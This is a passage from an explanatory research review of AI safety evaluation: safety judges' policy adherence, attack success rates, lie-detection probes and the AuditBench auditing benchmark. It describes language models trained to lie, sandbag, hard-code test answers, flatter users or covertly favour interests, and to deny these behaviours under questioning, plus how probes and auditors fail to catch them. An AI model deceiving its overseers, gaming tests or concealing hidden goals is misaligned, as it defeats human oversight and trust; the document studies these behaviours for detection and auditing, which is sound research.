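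The researchers wrote two altered versions of an ordinary policy. One treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other treated even neutral information on a sensitive topic as unsafe, so asking where to find help with self-harm would break the rules. The new policies should have changed more than 15 percent of the verdicts on 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, but the judges changed about 5 percent on average.

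The judges were about as accurate with no policy as with the original one. They seem to have relied mainly on a notion of safety learned in training, which happened to match the original policy. A normal validation would not reveal this, because it would test the judges on a policy they already followed.

Most of the judges could follow a policy that made only ball sports unsafe, classifying more than 95 percent of a set of texts about sports and other topics correctly. The researchers also replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "category 1" and "category 2" while keeping the criteria the same, which more than doubled the number of verdicts that changed with the policy.

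Changing more verdicts does not always make more of them correct. Across three datasets, the neutral labels raised balanced accuracy under the changed policies in eight of ten comparisons, in one case from 57.5 to 68.1 percent. But in another they lowered it from 68.4 to 49.4 percent. Anyone using neutral labels should check the judge's accuracy on examples labelled under the new policy.

Judges' errors were easier to fix when they came from missing knowledge than from a conflicting notion of safety. On 194 English prompts containing slang or events from after July 2024, adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the judges' average F1 by 0.06. On the multilingual prompts, explaining local terms made no consistent difference, probably because most of the judges already knew the terms.

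*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) seems to contradict the main finding. Its four main judges changed 32 to 71 percent of their verdicts on AI agents' actions when a lenient policy replaced a strict one, almost always from unsafe to safe. However, the sample deliberately included many borderline cases, where human labels also depended on how strict the policy was. Relaxing a familiar rule may also be easier for a judge than applying one that conflicts with its training. The direction of the changes doesn't show that the judges changed the right number of verdicts.

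Weng and colleagues also found that judges changed some verdicts when a policy was reworded without changing its meaning, which three people checked. After subtracting the changes that occurred when they ran the same prompt again, the researchers report a largest effect of 9.1 percent of verdicts, although their results include 10.4 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Of the four main judges, GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected by rewording under one policy and the most affected under another.

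Alloula and colleagues found signs of rank reversals too. Claude 3.5 Haiku was one of the worst judges on the multilingual prompts but the best on the prompts with new slang and events. Claude 4.5 Sonnet came first in Korean and seventh in Japanese. The scores on the three datasets were not significantly correlated. Some of these reversals are probably noise, since there were only about 195 prompts per language. At an accuracy of 70 percent, that gives a margin of error of about 6 points. The researchers ran each judge five times, but this doesn't reduce that margin.

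Their clearer finding is that the judges that adapted most to one new policy also tended to adapt most to the other, but were not consistently the most accurate under the original policy. GPT-5.2 was among the most adaptable and Claude 4.5 Sonnet among the least. An evaluator with an unusual policy therefore can't choose a judge by its agreement with human labels based on an ordinary policy.

### Correcting success rates by precision

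Multiplying an attack's success rate by the judge's precision is a simple correction that can show when most of the attack's apparent successes are false alarms. If a judge flags at least one output for 90 of 100 requests and its precision is 22 percent, the corrected number of successes is about 20.

That figure is right only if the judge misses no harmful outputs and the evaluator counts one randomly chosen flagged output per request. An attack that collects many flagged outputs may do better. With five flagged outputs for each of the 90 requests and independent errors, the chance that at least one of the five is harmful is 1 − 0.78⁵, or 71 percent, which gives 64 successes instead of 20. But a judge that wrongly flags one output for a request will probably wrongly flag others for the same request, so the true number would usually lie between 20 and 64. Best-of-N's fall from first place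 to last may therefore be partly a result of the correction.

Schwinn and colleagues also recommend collecting several flagged outputs per request before counting a success. This helps when the errors are independent, but it helps little when the same error recurs across the outputs.

Evaluators have to measure a judge's precision separately for each attack and target system. Precision also doesn't account for harmful outputs that the judge missed. The usual rate correction adjusts for both false positives and false negatives, but it requires the false negative rate, which evaluators can't estimate from a sample of flagged outputs.

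### Easier and harder test sets

Schwinn and colleagues also propose testing models only on requests whose outputs judges can assess. Their ReliableBench keeps the 41 of 100 requests on which the judges were most accurate, which raises the judges' average accuracy to 70 percent.

Some of this gain is probably luck, because the researchers used the same labels to choose the requests and measure the improvement. If the 2,746 outputs were spread evenly, each request would have about 27. Even if all 100 requests were equally hard to judge, picking the best 41 would raise the measured accuracy by roughly 5 to 9 points, depending on how similar the judges' errors were. Testing the judges on new outputs for the same 41 requests would show how much of the gain is real.

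A larger problem is that the selection leaves out requests that are hard to judge. The researchers suggest that subtle propaganda may be harder to detect than explicit violence. If so, a benchmark of easily judged requests would barely test for propaganda, and a developer might improve a model's score without making it less likely to produce propaganda. ReliableBench may be useful for comparing attacks, but a good score on it is not evidence that a model is safe on the other 59 requests.

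JudgeStressTest, by contrast, contains 971 outputs that at most one of the four judges classified correctly. The judges share many of these failures. One judge was right on 54 percent of outputs overall, but on only 17 percent of those that the other three all got wrong. These shared failures are also a reason not to rely on a panel of judges, since on some requests the four agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong.

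A stress test is useful for finding weaknesses, but not for ranking new judges against the four used to define it. By construction, those four average at most 25 percent on the test, which is worse than random guessing. Scores on it also don't estimate accuracy in use, where most cases are easier.

### Fresh human labels

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each target system and attack. This addresses the problem most directly, but it requires new labels for each combination. If a judge's precision is about 22 percent, an evaluator needs about 66 labelled flags to estimate that precision to within 10 percentage points. For 20 combinations of system and attack, that is about 1,300 labels.

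Some of the labeled outputs should be ones that the judge passed. If 300 randomly chosen ones are all harmless, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 1 percent of the passed outputs are harmful. That limit may still be too high, because in the earlier example with 10,000 outputs, it would allow for about 93 harmful outputs that the judge missed, compared with 160 that it caught.

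A judge can also agree perfectly with labels for "complied with the request" and still give a misleading measure of harm if the requests are badly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from an earlier study, which had reported success rates of over 80 percent on such requests for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case, and that seven were borderline.

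Large benchmark projects already combine judges with new human labels. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, calibrated a panel of language models against human labels and used it to score eight open models. They found that language-model judges tended to label safe responses as unsafe. They also left one of their twelve attacks out of the results because of a limitation in the automated scoring. The other eleven attacks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.1 percent to 18.7 percent. Three of the larger models appeared safer under attack than without it, and Maple and colleagues list judge errors as one possible reason.

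## Lie detectors for language models

Harm is usually visible in a response, but whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model believes. Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), a contest for lie detectors, infers this belief from what the model says consistently, including when nothing pushes it to lie. Defining lies by belief separates them from honest mistakes, but it ignores whether the model means to mislead. EleutherAI (2026), a research group that competed, points out that under this definition a model counts as lying even if it announces a deceptive answer "for the purpose of this exercise" before saying that Ankara is in Luxembourg.

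### Training a probe on honest and deceptive instructions

Many lie-detecting probes follow a recipe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research published in 2025. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, use it in this form:

1. Take a simple statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
2. Insert it as the model's reply twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive.
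3. Ignore the last five tokens, which usually settle whether the statement is true.
4. Record the model's activations on the remaining tokens.
5. Fit a linear classifier that tells from the activations which instruction the model received.

The probe scores each token in a new response, and the average is the response's score. The evaluator usually sets the threshold for flagging a response by running the probe on answers to ordinary requests from a dataset called Alpaca and choosing the score that flags 1 percent of them.

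Because both replies contain the same words, the probe has to rely on how the instruction changed the model's internal state. It may therefore be detecting the deceptive instruction rather than a lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested probes on inserted replies that gave no answer, so neither instruction produced a lie. The probes could still tell the instructions apart, so success at this task doesn't show that a probe detects lies.

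### The best probe for each dataset

Natarajan and colleagues asked whether different kinds of deception need different probes. They wrote pairs of instructions for 16 kinds, including bluffing, concealment and white lies, and used each pair to train a probe on Google's Gemma 2 9B. In a preliminary comparison of 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 71 percent of the variation in performance. The layer, the training facts and the choice of tokens each explained less than 3 percent.

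They then tested the probes on ten datasets, which included lies told under pressure and deliberate failure on capability tests (sandbagging).

| Probe | How the researchers chose it | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Generic honest/deceptive instructions | In advance | 0.689 |
| Best single probe | On 50 separate responses from each of three datasets | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each dataset | By its score on that same dataset | 0.797 |

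An evaluator could not have obtained the 0.797, because picking the best probe for each dataset requires already knowing which responses are deceptive, which is what the probe is meant to detect. The figure is the most that any rule for choosing among these probes could have achieved on these data. An evaluator who had all those labels would do better to train a probe on them directly. Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

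Part of the gain is also luck. One dataset has only 27 honest and 27 deceptive responses. If all 16 probes had a true AUROC of 0.7 there and made independent errors, the best would score about 0.83 on average. If their scores had a correlation of 0.75, the best would still average about 0.76. But luck can't explain the largest gain, which was on a set of lies about well-known facts. The generic probe scored 0.374 there, worse than chance, and the best specialised probe scored 0.697.

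### Can an evaluator choose the right probe in advance?

Natarajan and colleagues offer evidence that matching can work without hindsight. They split each dataset in half at random, picked the best probe on one half and ranked the probes again on the other. The chosen probe came first again 45 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent by chance. So the differences between probes are partly real, and a modest labelled sample can help an evaluator choose. But this method still uses labels from the target dataset, so it doesn't show that someone could choose the right probe from a description of the threat.

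Their other experiment comes closer. For each of the 16 kinds of deception, they generated new test cases by instructing the model either to deceive in that way or not to. The matching probe was among the top three for 8 of the 16 kinds, compared with about three expected by chance. It beat the generic probe on 12 of the 16.

The researchers conclude that the ceiling is achievable in advance, but their results don't fully support this. The test cases and the training data both came from instructions to deceive, so matching was probably easier than it would be for deception that arises in some other way. The experiment also doesn't measure how much of the rise from 0.689 to 0.797 an evaluator could get on the original ten datasets. A direct test would be to choose a probe for each dataset from its description alone, before looking at any scores.

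### Checking what the model believes

Cooney and colleagues wanted examples of lying in which the model demonstrably knew its statement was false. For lies the model was instructed to tell, they kept only trivia questions that it answered correctly under a neutral prompt. For lies instilled by training, they built 13 model organisms from two Qwen models, including one that treats the user as female but denies knowing the user's gender.

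They kept a response only if the organism's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. That reasoning could have been a habit learned in training, so they also set new tasks that depended on the belief without asking about it, such as translating a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The gender organisms acted on the belief in 60 percent of cases when built on Qwen 3.5 and 78 percent when built on Qwen 3.6. The organisms trained to fail at mathematics reasoned about failing on 94 percent of new questions.

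This checking unavoidably biases the test. Showing that a model holds a hidden belief is a form of lie detection, so the test contains only lies that can be detected from the written reasoning. This favours a judge that reads the reasoning.

The study also tested two other detectors besides that judge and the Apollo probe. For the "did you lie?" probe, the model is asked that question after its answer, and the probe reads the activations at its yes-or-no reply. For the fourth detector, the model is asked 50 unrelated yes/no questions, and the detector uses the probabilities of the answers. All four detectors were tested on lies told on instruction by 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71, but the order of the detectors varied a great deal. The table gives balanced accuracy.

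| Target system | Judge of reasoning | Apollo probe | "Did you lie?" probe | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 98% | 84% | 73% | 78% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98% | 95% | 68% | 94% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 95% | 84% | 88% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53% | 84% | 74% | 84% |
| Organisms trained to lie (median) | 82% | 52% | 65% | 50% |

The judge was the best detector on most models but was close to chance on Llama 3.3 70B, probably because that model doesn't write out its reasoning before it answers. On the trained model organisms, the accuracy of the Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions detector fell to about chance.

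To find out why, Cooney and colleagues instructed an ordinary Qwen model to behave like the gender organisms. The Apollo probe still performed at chance, so it fails on this kind of lie even when the model has had no special training. The "did you lie?" probe reached 85 percent, which suggests that the special training weakens this probe.

That probe isn't dependable elsewhere either. EleutherAI reports that in the contest it had an AUROC of 0.338 on Gemma's responses in one validation dataset, while a probe that averages over the response had 0.812. On Gemma's responses in the other dataset, it had 0.705 and the averaging probe had 0.464. With about 400 responses per dataset, this change in ranking is too large to be noise.

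### Two ways to set one threshold

The Apollo and "did you lie?" probes had the same median AUROC on the trained organisms, 0.75, but balanced accuracies of 52 and 65 percent. They ranked lies above honest answers about equally well, so much of the difference in accuracy must come from where their thresholds fell.

A threshold can also change a published result without readers noticing. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96 percent of lies in a role-playing dataset while flagging 1 percent of ordinary responses. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying the released code, which set the threshold differently from the method in the paper. The paper describes this procedure:

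1. Score every token in each ordinary response.
2. Average the scores within each response.
3. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these averages, so that 1 percent of the responses exceed it.

The code did this instead:

1. Score every token in each ordinary response.
2. Put the tokens from all the responses into one pool.
3. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the pool, so that 1 percent of the *tokens* exceed it.

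In both versions, the probe then compares each new response's average score with the threshold. The code therefore applied a threshold meant for single tokens to averages, so the share of ordinary responses that exceed it may not be 1 percent.

An invented example shows how this can lower the threshold. Suppose there are 100 ordinary responses. Ninety-eight have 100 tokens each, of which 95 score 0 and 5 score 2, for an average of 0.1. The other two have only five tokens each. One scores 3 on every token, and the other scores 4 on every token. The method the paper describes sets the threshold at 3, and only the highest-scoring response exceeds it. The code pools all 9,810 tokens, and the two short responses supply only ten of the 98 highest-scoring tokens, so the threshold is 2. Both short responses now exceed it, which doubles the false positive rate to 2 percent. A lie with an average score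 of 2.5 would count as caught under the code's threshold but missed under the paper's.

The opposite error is also possible. Without the short replies, the pooled threshold would still be 2, but no response would average more than 0.1, so the probe would miss many lies it could have caught.

With the described calibration, the share of lies caught fell from 96 to 73.2 percent. Changing the threshold doesn't change the probe or its AUROC, so comparing detectors by AUROC would not reveal the problem. An evaluator can detect it by applying the final threshold to new ordinary responses and counting how many it flags.

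A detector can rank lies well above honest answers and still miss them at a correctly set threshold. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) reports a probe with an AUROC of 0.936 on lies in which Llama 3.3 70B denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question. At the threshold that flagged 1 percent of Alpaca answers, the probe caught none of the 139 lies. Even with thresholds set on each dataset's own honest answers, at a 1 percent false positive rate, none of the six detectors compared caught more than 47 percent of lies on average for any model.

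### One general probe or several narrow ones

Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to define the deception they fear and use a probe that matches it. This is practical when the evaluator controls the question. For example, an evaluator who asks a model whether it deliberately fails mathematics tests knows that any lie will be a denial. But a company monitoring ordinary conversations doesn't know what kind of lie to expect, and neither does an auditor looking for an unknown goal.

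Even when the scenario is known, it may be unclear which probe to use. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, and a customer asks about the 737 MAX. A lie in this scenario could be concealment, a response to pressure or an outright falsehood. The generic probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, while the probe for outright lies correctly did not.

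von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, provide a possible explanation, which is that many probes confuse honesty with obedience. In one of their tests, the model must add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct reply uses round brackets, so it disobeys, while the wrong reply has the right format. The Apollo probe had an AUROC of 0.170 on this test and the "did you lie?" probe 0.141, so both usually rated the truthful answer as the lie.

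To fix this, the researchers trained a general probe on simple facts and added examples with instructions to give a wrong answer, so that following instructions no longer always meant answering truthfully. They compared it with earlier probes on Llama 3.3 70B, which answered factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and in roles such as a conspiracy theorist.

| Probe | AUROC, each answer after its own prompt | AUROC, both answers after the role's prompt |
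|---|---|---|
| New general probe | 0.980 | 0.976 |
| Cundy and Gleave's probe | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Apollo probe | 0.862 | 0.438 |

The general probe performed best even though it was given no information about which role the model would play. This is evidence against the need for specialised probes, though the same researchers designed both the probe and the tests around the same suspected weaknesses. They also count role-played falsehoods as lies, which an evaluator worried only about intentional deception may not want.

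The "universal" probe in Natarajan and colleagues' comparison was a weaker baseline because it was the best probe trained on a single pair of instructions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on one kind of falsehood missed sycophantic lies, while a probe trained on every kind did well on all of them. But variety alone may not be enough. When Cooney and colleagues trained the Apollo probe on Natarajan and colleagues' more varied instructions, its median balanced accuracy fell from 84 to 81 percent. It rose from 84 to 92 percent on Qwen 3.6 27B and fell from 95 to 82 percent on Qwen 3.5 27B.

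A lie detector can perform much worse when it is trained on the wrong kind of lie. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested a probe trained on role-played deception on sandbagging. Its AUROC was 0.606, compared with 0.869 for a probe trained on sandbagging. They nearly closed the gap by using sandbagging labels to choose which activation features the role-play probe used, but they call that result an upper bound because it needed the labels.

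Al Zami and colleagues' results on Llama allow a rough estimate of how good the guess has to be. Probes trained on one dataset averaged 0.983 on that dataset and 0.732 on the others, and some did worse than chance. Probes trained on five datasets averaged 0.850 on a sixth that they had not seen. If p is the chance of guessing correctly, the narrow probe does better on average when

0.983p + 0.732(1 − p) > 0.850,

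which means that p must be above 0.47. This is generous to the narrow probe, because an evaluator with labelled examples of the expected lie could also add them to the general probe's training data.

General detectors can fail on new kinds of lies too. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes language models fine-tuned on six of 12 settings to recognise their own lies. Their AUROC was 0.95 on the kinds of lies they were trained on but only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, and larger models without this training often did better. Al Zami and colleagues built their own detector from role-play and from questions the model could or could not answer. It averaged 0.906 on the five datasets used to develop it, compared with 0.778 for an instruction-trained probe. On eight of the contest's datasets, the detector scored 0.657 and the same kind of probe scored 0.784.

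Running all 16 specialised probes at once would remove the need to guess the kind of lie in advance, but it would produce more false alarms. If each probe independently flagged 1 percent of honest responses, together they would flag about 15 percent. Many of the probes respond to the same features, so the real figure would be lower, but the benefit of running all 16 would be smaller too. EleutherAI favours several narrow probes with a system that decides when to use each. Its contest entry did a simple version of this, using its one linear probe only when the model had used tools and a judge found no factual claims to check. The system could check both conditions from the transcript without knowing what kind of lie to expect.

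## Auditing tools tested on models with implanted behaviours

An auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a model must find the situation in which it misbehaves before a lie detector has a statement to score. AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues built to compare tools for this job, contains 56 target models, each given one implanted behaviour and then trained not to admit to it.

### Making the target models

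All 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play PRISM-4, a fictional assistant. Some of the 14 implanted behaviours are obvious, such as flattering every user, while others appear only in particular situations. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but behaves normally with everyone else. Another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways:

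- **Transcripts.** The model trained on 6,000 conversations with a second model that had instructions to behave this way.
- **Synthetic documents.** The model trained on 40,000 invented documents describing PRISM-4 as having the behaviour.

They then trained each version not to confess, again in two ways:

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT).** The model imitated interrogations from which the researchers had removed every confession.
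- **Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO).** The model saw both a confession and a cleaned-up reply, and learned to prefer the cleaned-up one.

Before this second stage, models trained on documents confessed on about 51 percent of test questions, and those trained on transcripts on about 9 percent. KTO reduced these rates to about 2 and 1 percent.

The KTO models also had an unintended flaw at first. In about 11 percent of the training pairs, the preferred text was a user's message instead of the assistant's reply, so the models sometimes finished an answer and then invented the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues found such messages in 20 percent of 11,060 audit transcripts, and almost all of the affected transcripts came from KTO models. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. The results below are for the corrected models.

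### The investigator and its tools

The investigator is an AI agent that can always chat with the target and change the target's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation). The researchers tested the investigator with no other tool, a setup they call the default agent, and with each of 12 tools.

| Tool | What the agent gets |
|---|---|
| Prefilling | Replies whose opening words the agent has written |
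| User sampling | Messages the target writes when made to play the user |
| Text completion | The target's continuation of plain text, with no chat format |
| Petri | Results of an automated search for bad behaviour |
| Steering (two versions) | Answers produced after adding a vector to the target's activations |
| Sparse autoencoder | Labels for concepts that seem active inside the target |
| Activation oracle | Another model's description of the target's activations |
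| Logit lens | Words that the target's middle layers point towards |

Prefilling, user sampling and text completion also have "scaffolded" versions, which bring the total to 12. In these versions, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, and the agent receives all of the target's outputs at once. One of the steering tools uses an "honesty" vector, the difference between the target's activations on an honest and a deceptive answer.

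Each combination of target and tool had 16 runs, and a run succeeded if any of the agent's ten guesses was right. Wrong guesses were not penalised and every target had an implanted behaviour, so AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms.

### Which tools helped on which models

The default agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. Scaffolded text completion raised this to 58.0 percent, the highest average of any tool, while honesty steering lowered it to 22.3 percent. Each average covers 896 runs, so chance in individual runs can't explain gaps this large.

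The averages conceal large differences between the four kinds of target:

- On models trained on documents with SFT, the easiest group, the white-box tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent.
- On KTO models, the white-box tools did worse than the default agent, by 3.5 points with documents and 3.8 points with transcripts.
- On models trained on transcripts with KTO, the hardest group, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than no tool, and none gained more than 2.1 points.

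Scaffolded text completion's lead therefore comes from the other three groups. It gained 22.5 points on average but at most 2.1 in the hardest group, so it must have gained at least 29 points on average in the rest. It works especially well on models trained on documents, probably because these models learned their behaviour from plain text.

The smaller differences are less certain. Each group has 14 models and 224 runs per tool, so the 95 percent margin on the difference between one tool and the default agent could be as large as 8 points. All 12 tools were also compared with the same default score, so if the default agent was lucky in the hardest group, most tools would fall below it for that reason alone. Chance could barely explain the white-box tools' change from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 3.5, and it could not explain why text completion's advantage nearly disappeared. These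 margins don't account for the small number of behaviours, and a different set of 14 could change the averages considerably.

The best tool depends on the behaviour too. One model is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when someone mentions specific legislation. When the model was trained with documents and SFT, the default agent found this in 1 run of 16. The sparse autoencoder raised that to 8, the activation oracle to 14 and scaffolded text completion to 15. For the model that favours Anthropic researchers, no white-box tool helped. Scaffolded user sampling found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs when the model was trained with documents and 14 of 16 when it was trained with transcripts. It worked because the tool made the target write as a user, and the target wrote that it worked at Anthropic.

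### When good evidence doesn't help the agent

A full comparison takes 13 × 56 × 16 = 11,648 investigations. That is too many to repeat for every change to a tool, so Sheshadri and colleagues also wrote two tests that take little compute and need no agent. In one, a language model reads a tool's output and makes ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. In the other, a judge given the hidden behaviour decides whether each piece of output is strong evidence of it. A tool passes this second test on a given model if at least 10 percent of its outputs are judged to be strong evidence.

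Tools that did well on these tests often failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

Agents underuse good tools. Agents given plain text completion never called it in two thirds of runs. In the document-trained models, agents with the plain version succeeded only about 15 percent of the time on behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably revealed. Both versions gave the same access, but the scaffolded one didn't depend on the agent to think of good inputs.

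Tools can also distract the agents that use them. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as the default agent, and in half of those runs their questions tested ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering made targets report faults they didn't have, which agents then investigated. On the easiest group, Petri lowered the agent's score by 5 points and honesty steering lowered it by 11.

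The third cause is that recognising evidence of a known behaviour is easier than inferring an unknown behaviour from the same evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test answers. For this model, the sparse autoencoder returned a label about the input and output formats of programming contests. A judge who knew about the cheating could see the connection, but agents kept asking general questions about coding.

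This gap matters for tuning because the researchers used the strong-evidence test to choose the tools' settings. They tried nine steering strengths, 11 thresholds for filtering the autoencoder's labels and 15 for filtering the logit lens. That test can favour output that makes sense only to someone who already knows the answer, and it doesn't penalise false leads. A steering strength that produces more true admissions might also produce more false ones. The simpler tests also ran the autoencoder, the activation oracle and the logit lens on a single question, "What is your goal?", whereas the agent received results from 50 prompts. A tool can therefore improve on a simpler test while getting worse in an audit, even without overfitting to particular models.

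### Overfitting or harder targets

The researchers chose these settings using 12 development models, all trained with SFT. The white-box tools helped on models trained with SFT on documents but hurt on models trained with KTO, which looks like overfitting.

Some of the fall in success is surely due to harder targets, because the default agent, which has no such settings to tune, also did worse. It averaged 35.5 percent overall and 40.2 percent on the easiest group, which implies about 34 percent on the other three. But the white-box tools' performance fell relative to the default agent's, so harder targets can't be the whole explanation.

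Two other explanations remain. The chosen settings may have suited those 12 models by luck, which would be adaptive overfitting, or they may suit SFT models but not KTO models, which would be distribution shift. Comparing SFT with KTO models can't separate these explanations, because an advantage due to luck would also disappear on new SFT models. The other 16 SFT models are the natural test. If the tools' advantage over the default agent is about as large there as on the 12 development models, luck is not the main problem, though with so few models only a big difference would show up. Someone could also choose new settings on a few KTO models and test them on the rest. If the tools' advantage returned, the old settings were the problem.

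Later work suggests that the design of the tools mattered at least as much as the models they were tested on. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) introduced a different honesty-steering tool, which uses new examples to find the honesty vector and applies it in a new way. On AuditBench's document-trained models, the new tool found the hidden behaviour 83 to 91 percent of the time, compared with 35 to 39 percent for the original tool and 42 to 44 percent without steering. These results cover both SFT and KTO models, so KTO does not make document-trained models inherently resistant to white-box tools.

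White-box tools did surprisingly badly in the original ranking, given that KTO taught the models to resist ordinary questioning, with no attempt to hide anything from tools that look inside them. AuditBench ranked particular implementations, so these results don't establish that interpretability has little to offer auditors. Honesty steering went from well below the default agent to far above it when someone else built the tool. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports that another white-box approach, which trains models to report their own learned behaviours, beat every earlier tool on AuditBench with the standard investigator.

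The difference between models trained on documents and those trained on transcripts has proved more persistent. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests a tool that compares a target model's weights with the original model's and keeps only the main direction of change. The tool did much better than earlier methods on models trained on documents, but stayed near the baseline on those trained on transcripts.

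Different tools have done best in other auditing tests. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* found that interpretability tools and a search through the training data were key to uncovering the hidden objective in an earlier auditing game. That game involved only one model, so its result is weak evidence of how well these tools work on average.

### Models that may not know what they do

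KTO models rarely confess, which could mean either that they are hiding their behaviour or that they don't know about it. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, suspect that many AuditBench models don't know. Models trained on transcripts rarely described their behaviour even before they were trained to conceal it, with a confession rate of 9 percent. Models trained on documents that described them talked about their behaviour readily.

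Prasanna and colleagues tested this with distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. They collected answers to everyday questions from 14 AuditBench models trained on documents with SFT, then trained the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B to imitate each one. The students confessed much more often than their teachers. Under the most direct system prompt, the average confession rate rose from 22 percent in the teachers to 65 percent in the students, with each student measured at the point in training when it confessed most. Removing every answer that visibly displayed the behaviour made no significant difference, so the students had mostly picked it up from subtler patterns in the answers. Students of a normal model almost never confessed to 12 of the 14 behaviours, so the training itself probably did not produce the confessions.

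The students' confession rates rose much less when the teachers were KTO models. Prasanna and colleagues think KTO may have destroyed the models' awareness of their own behaviour. It is also possible that KTO instils a deeper habit of concealment, which the students inherit.

If they are right, the hardest AuditBench models are not necessarily the most realistic. A tool that gets models to admit things might work on a system that deliberately hides a goal, because that system knows what it is hiding, but fail on a KTO model that has nothing to admit. The hard group could be the better guide to a system that flatters users because of a quirk in its training, since that system may be unaware of the quirk. An auditor who doesn't know which kind of flaw to expect has no good reason to prefer the ranking of tools from one group over the other.

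### The Model Organism Lottery

AuditBench varies how the models were trained but doesn't equalise how strongly they show their implanted behaviour. Some of the difference between its four groups could arise because some models misbehave more often and are easier to catch.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) made 61 small models (about 1 billion parameters each), each with one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted the amount of training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, usually within 6 percentage points of a reference model. They then tried to read the quirk from the models' activations with four white-box techniques.

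Success still varied widely with the training method. The method that produced the most readable models depended on the quirk, the technique and the base model. Repeating the training with the data in a different order made little difference, at least for the cake models, so random variation in training is not the main cause. Using a different process to make new training data for the same quirk did affect success.

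Quirks were especially hard to identify in two kinds of model. In the first, the researchers put the quirk into part of the base model's original training data, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise than adding it in a separate stage at the end. The second kind learned the quirk by imitating a quirky model from a different family. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1 percent of the time in directly trained models and 16.3 percent of the time in these imitators. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that training directly on unnatural text leaves a signature that makes the quirk easy to identify. An imitator learns only from another model's ordinary-sounding answers, so it may not acquire that signature.

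Mixing equal amounts of unrelated text into the training data, a popular remedy for unrealistic model organisms, did not reliably make quirks harder to find, as it is supposed to. Across eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made the quirk harder to find in two, easier to find in two, and changed little in four.

Wang and colleagues reexamined 19 of these models and again found that a tool, in this case the logit lens, worked less well on the more damaged ones. Its success had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the model's score on a general knowledge test. Damage can therefore make a tool look worse than it would on an undamaged model, while unnatural traces can make it look better, so a tool may do better or worse on real flaws than on model organisms. According to Wang and colleagues, AuditBench reported how strongly its models show their implanted behaviours but not how well they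 had kept their other abilities. Sheshadri and colleagues have since checked three of the corrected KTO models, which kept about 95 percent of the original model's ability to follow instructions but sometimes wandered off topic or made up facts.

The lottery study has its own limits, as its models are tiny by current standards and its quirks are harmless. It also measures each technique on a different scale, so it can't directly show which is best. But it does show that a comparison based on one training recipe could easily have come out differently with another.

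### Audits that erase the behaviour

Some auditing methods change the target's weights and so, unlike prompting, may remove the behaviour before anyone can observe it.

In one experiment, researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B to obey instructions hidden in code within a prompt, and to deny having done so. The model obeyed 81 percent of the time and confessed in under 1 percent of cases. The researchers then gave it a form of honesty training, in which it practised admitting factual mistakes. Confessions rose to 59 percent, but the model now obeyed the hidden instructions only 8 percent of the time, so most of the confessions were false. It also confessed on 28 percent of prompts that contained no hidden instruction.

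Fine-tuning on just 500 examples of ordinary chat caused a similar collapse, from 82 to 8 percent, so the effect was not specific to honesty training. In a smaller test, a flattery model trained on synthetic documents went from flattering the user in 22 of 25 answers to none. Implanted behaviours may be much easier to erase than those that develop throughout a model's training. If so, such experiments are weak evidence of how fine-tuning audits would perform on real flaws. Anyone testing such an audit should at least measure whether the behaviour is still there after fine-tuning, and count only confessions from models that still have it.

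### Checking that the behaviour is there

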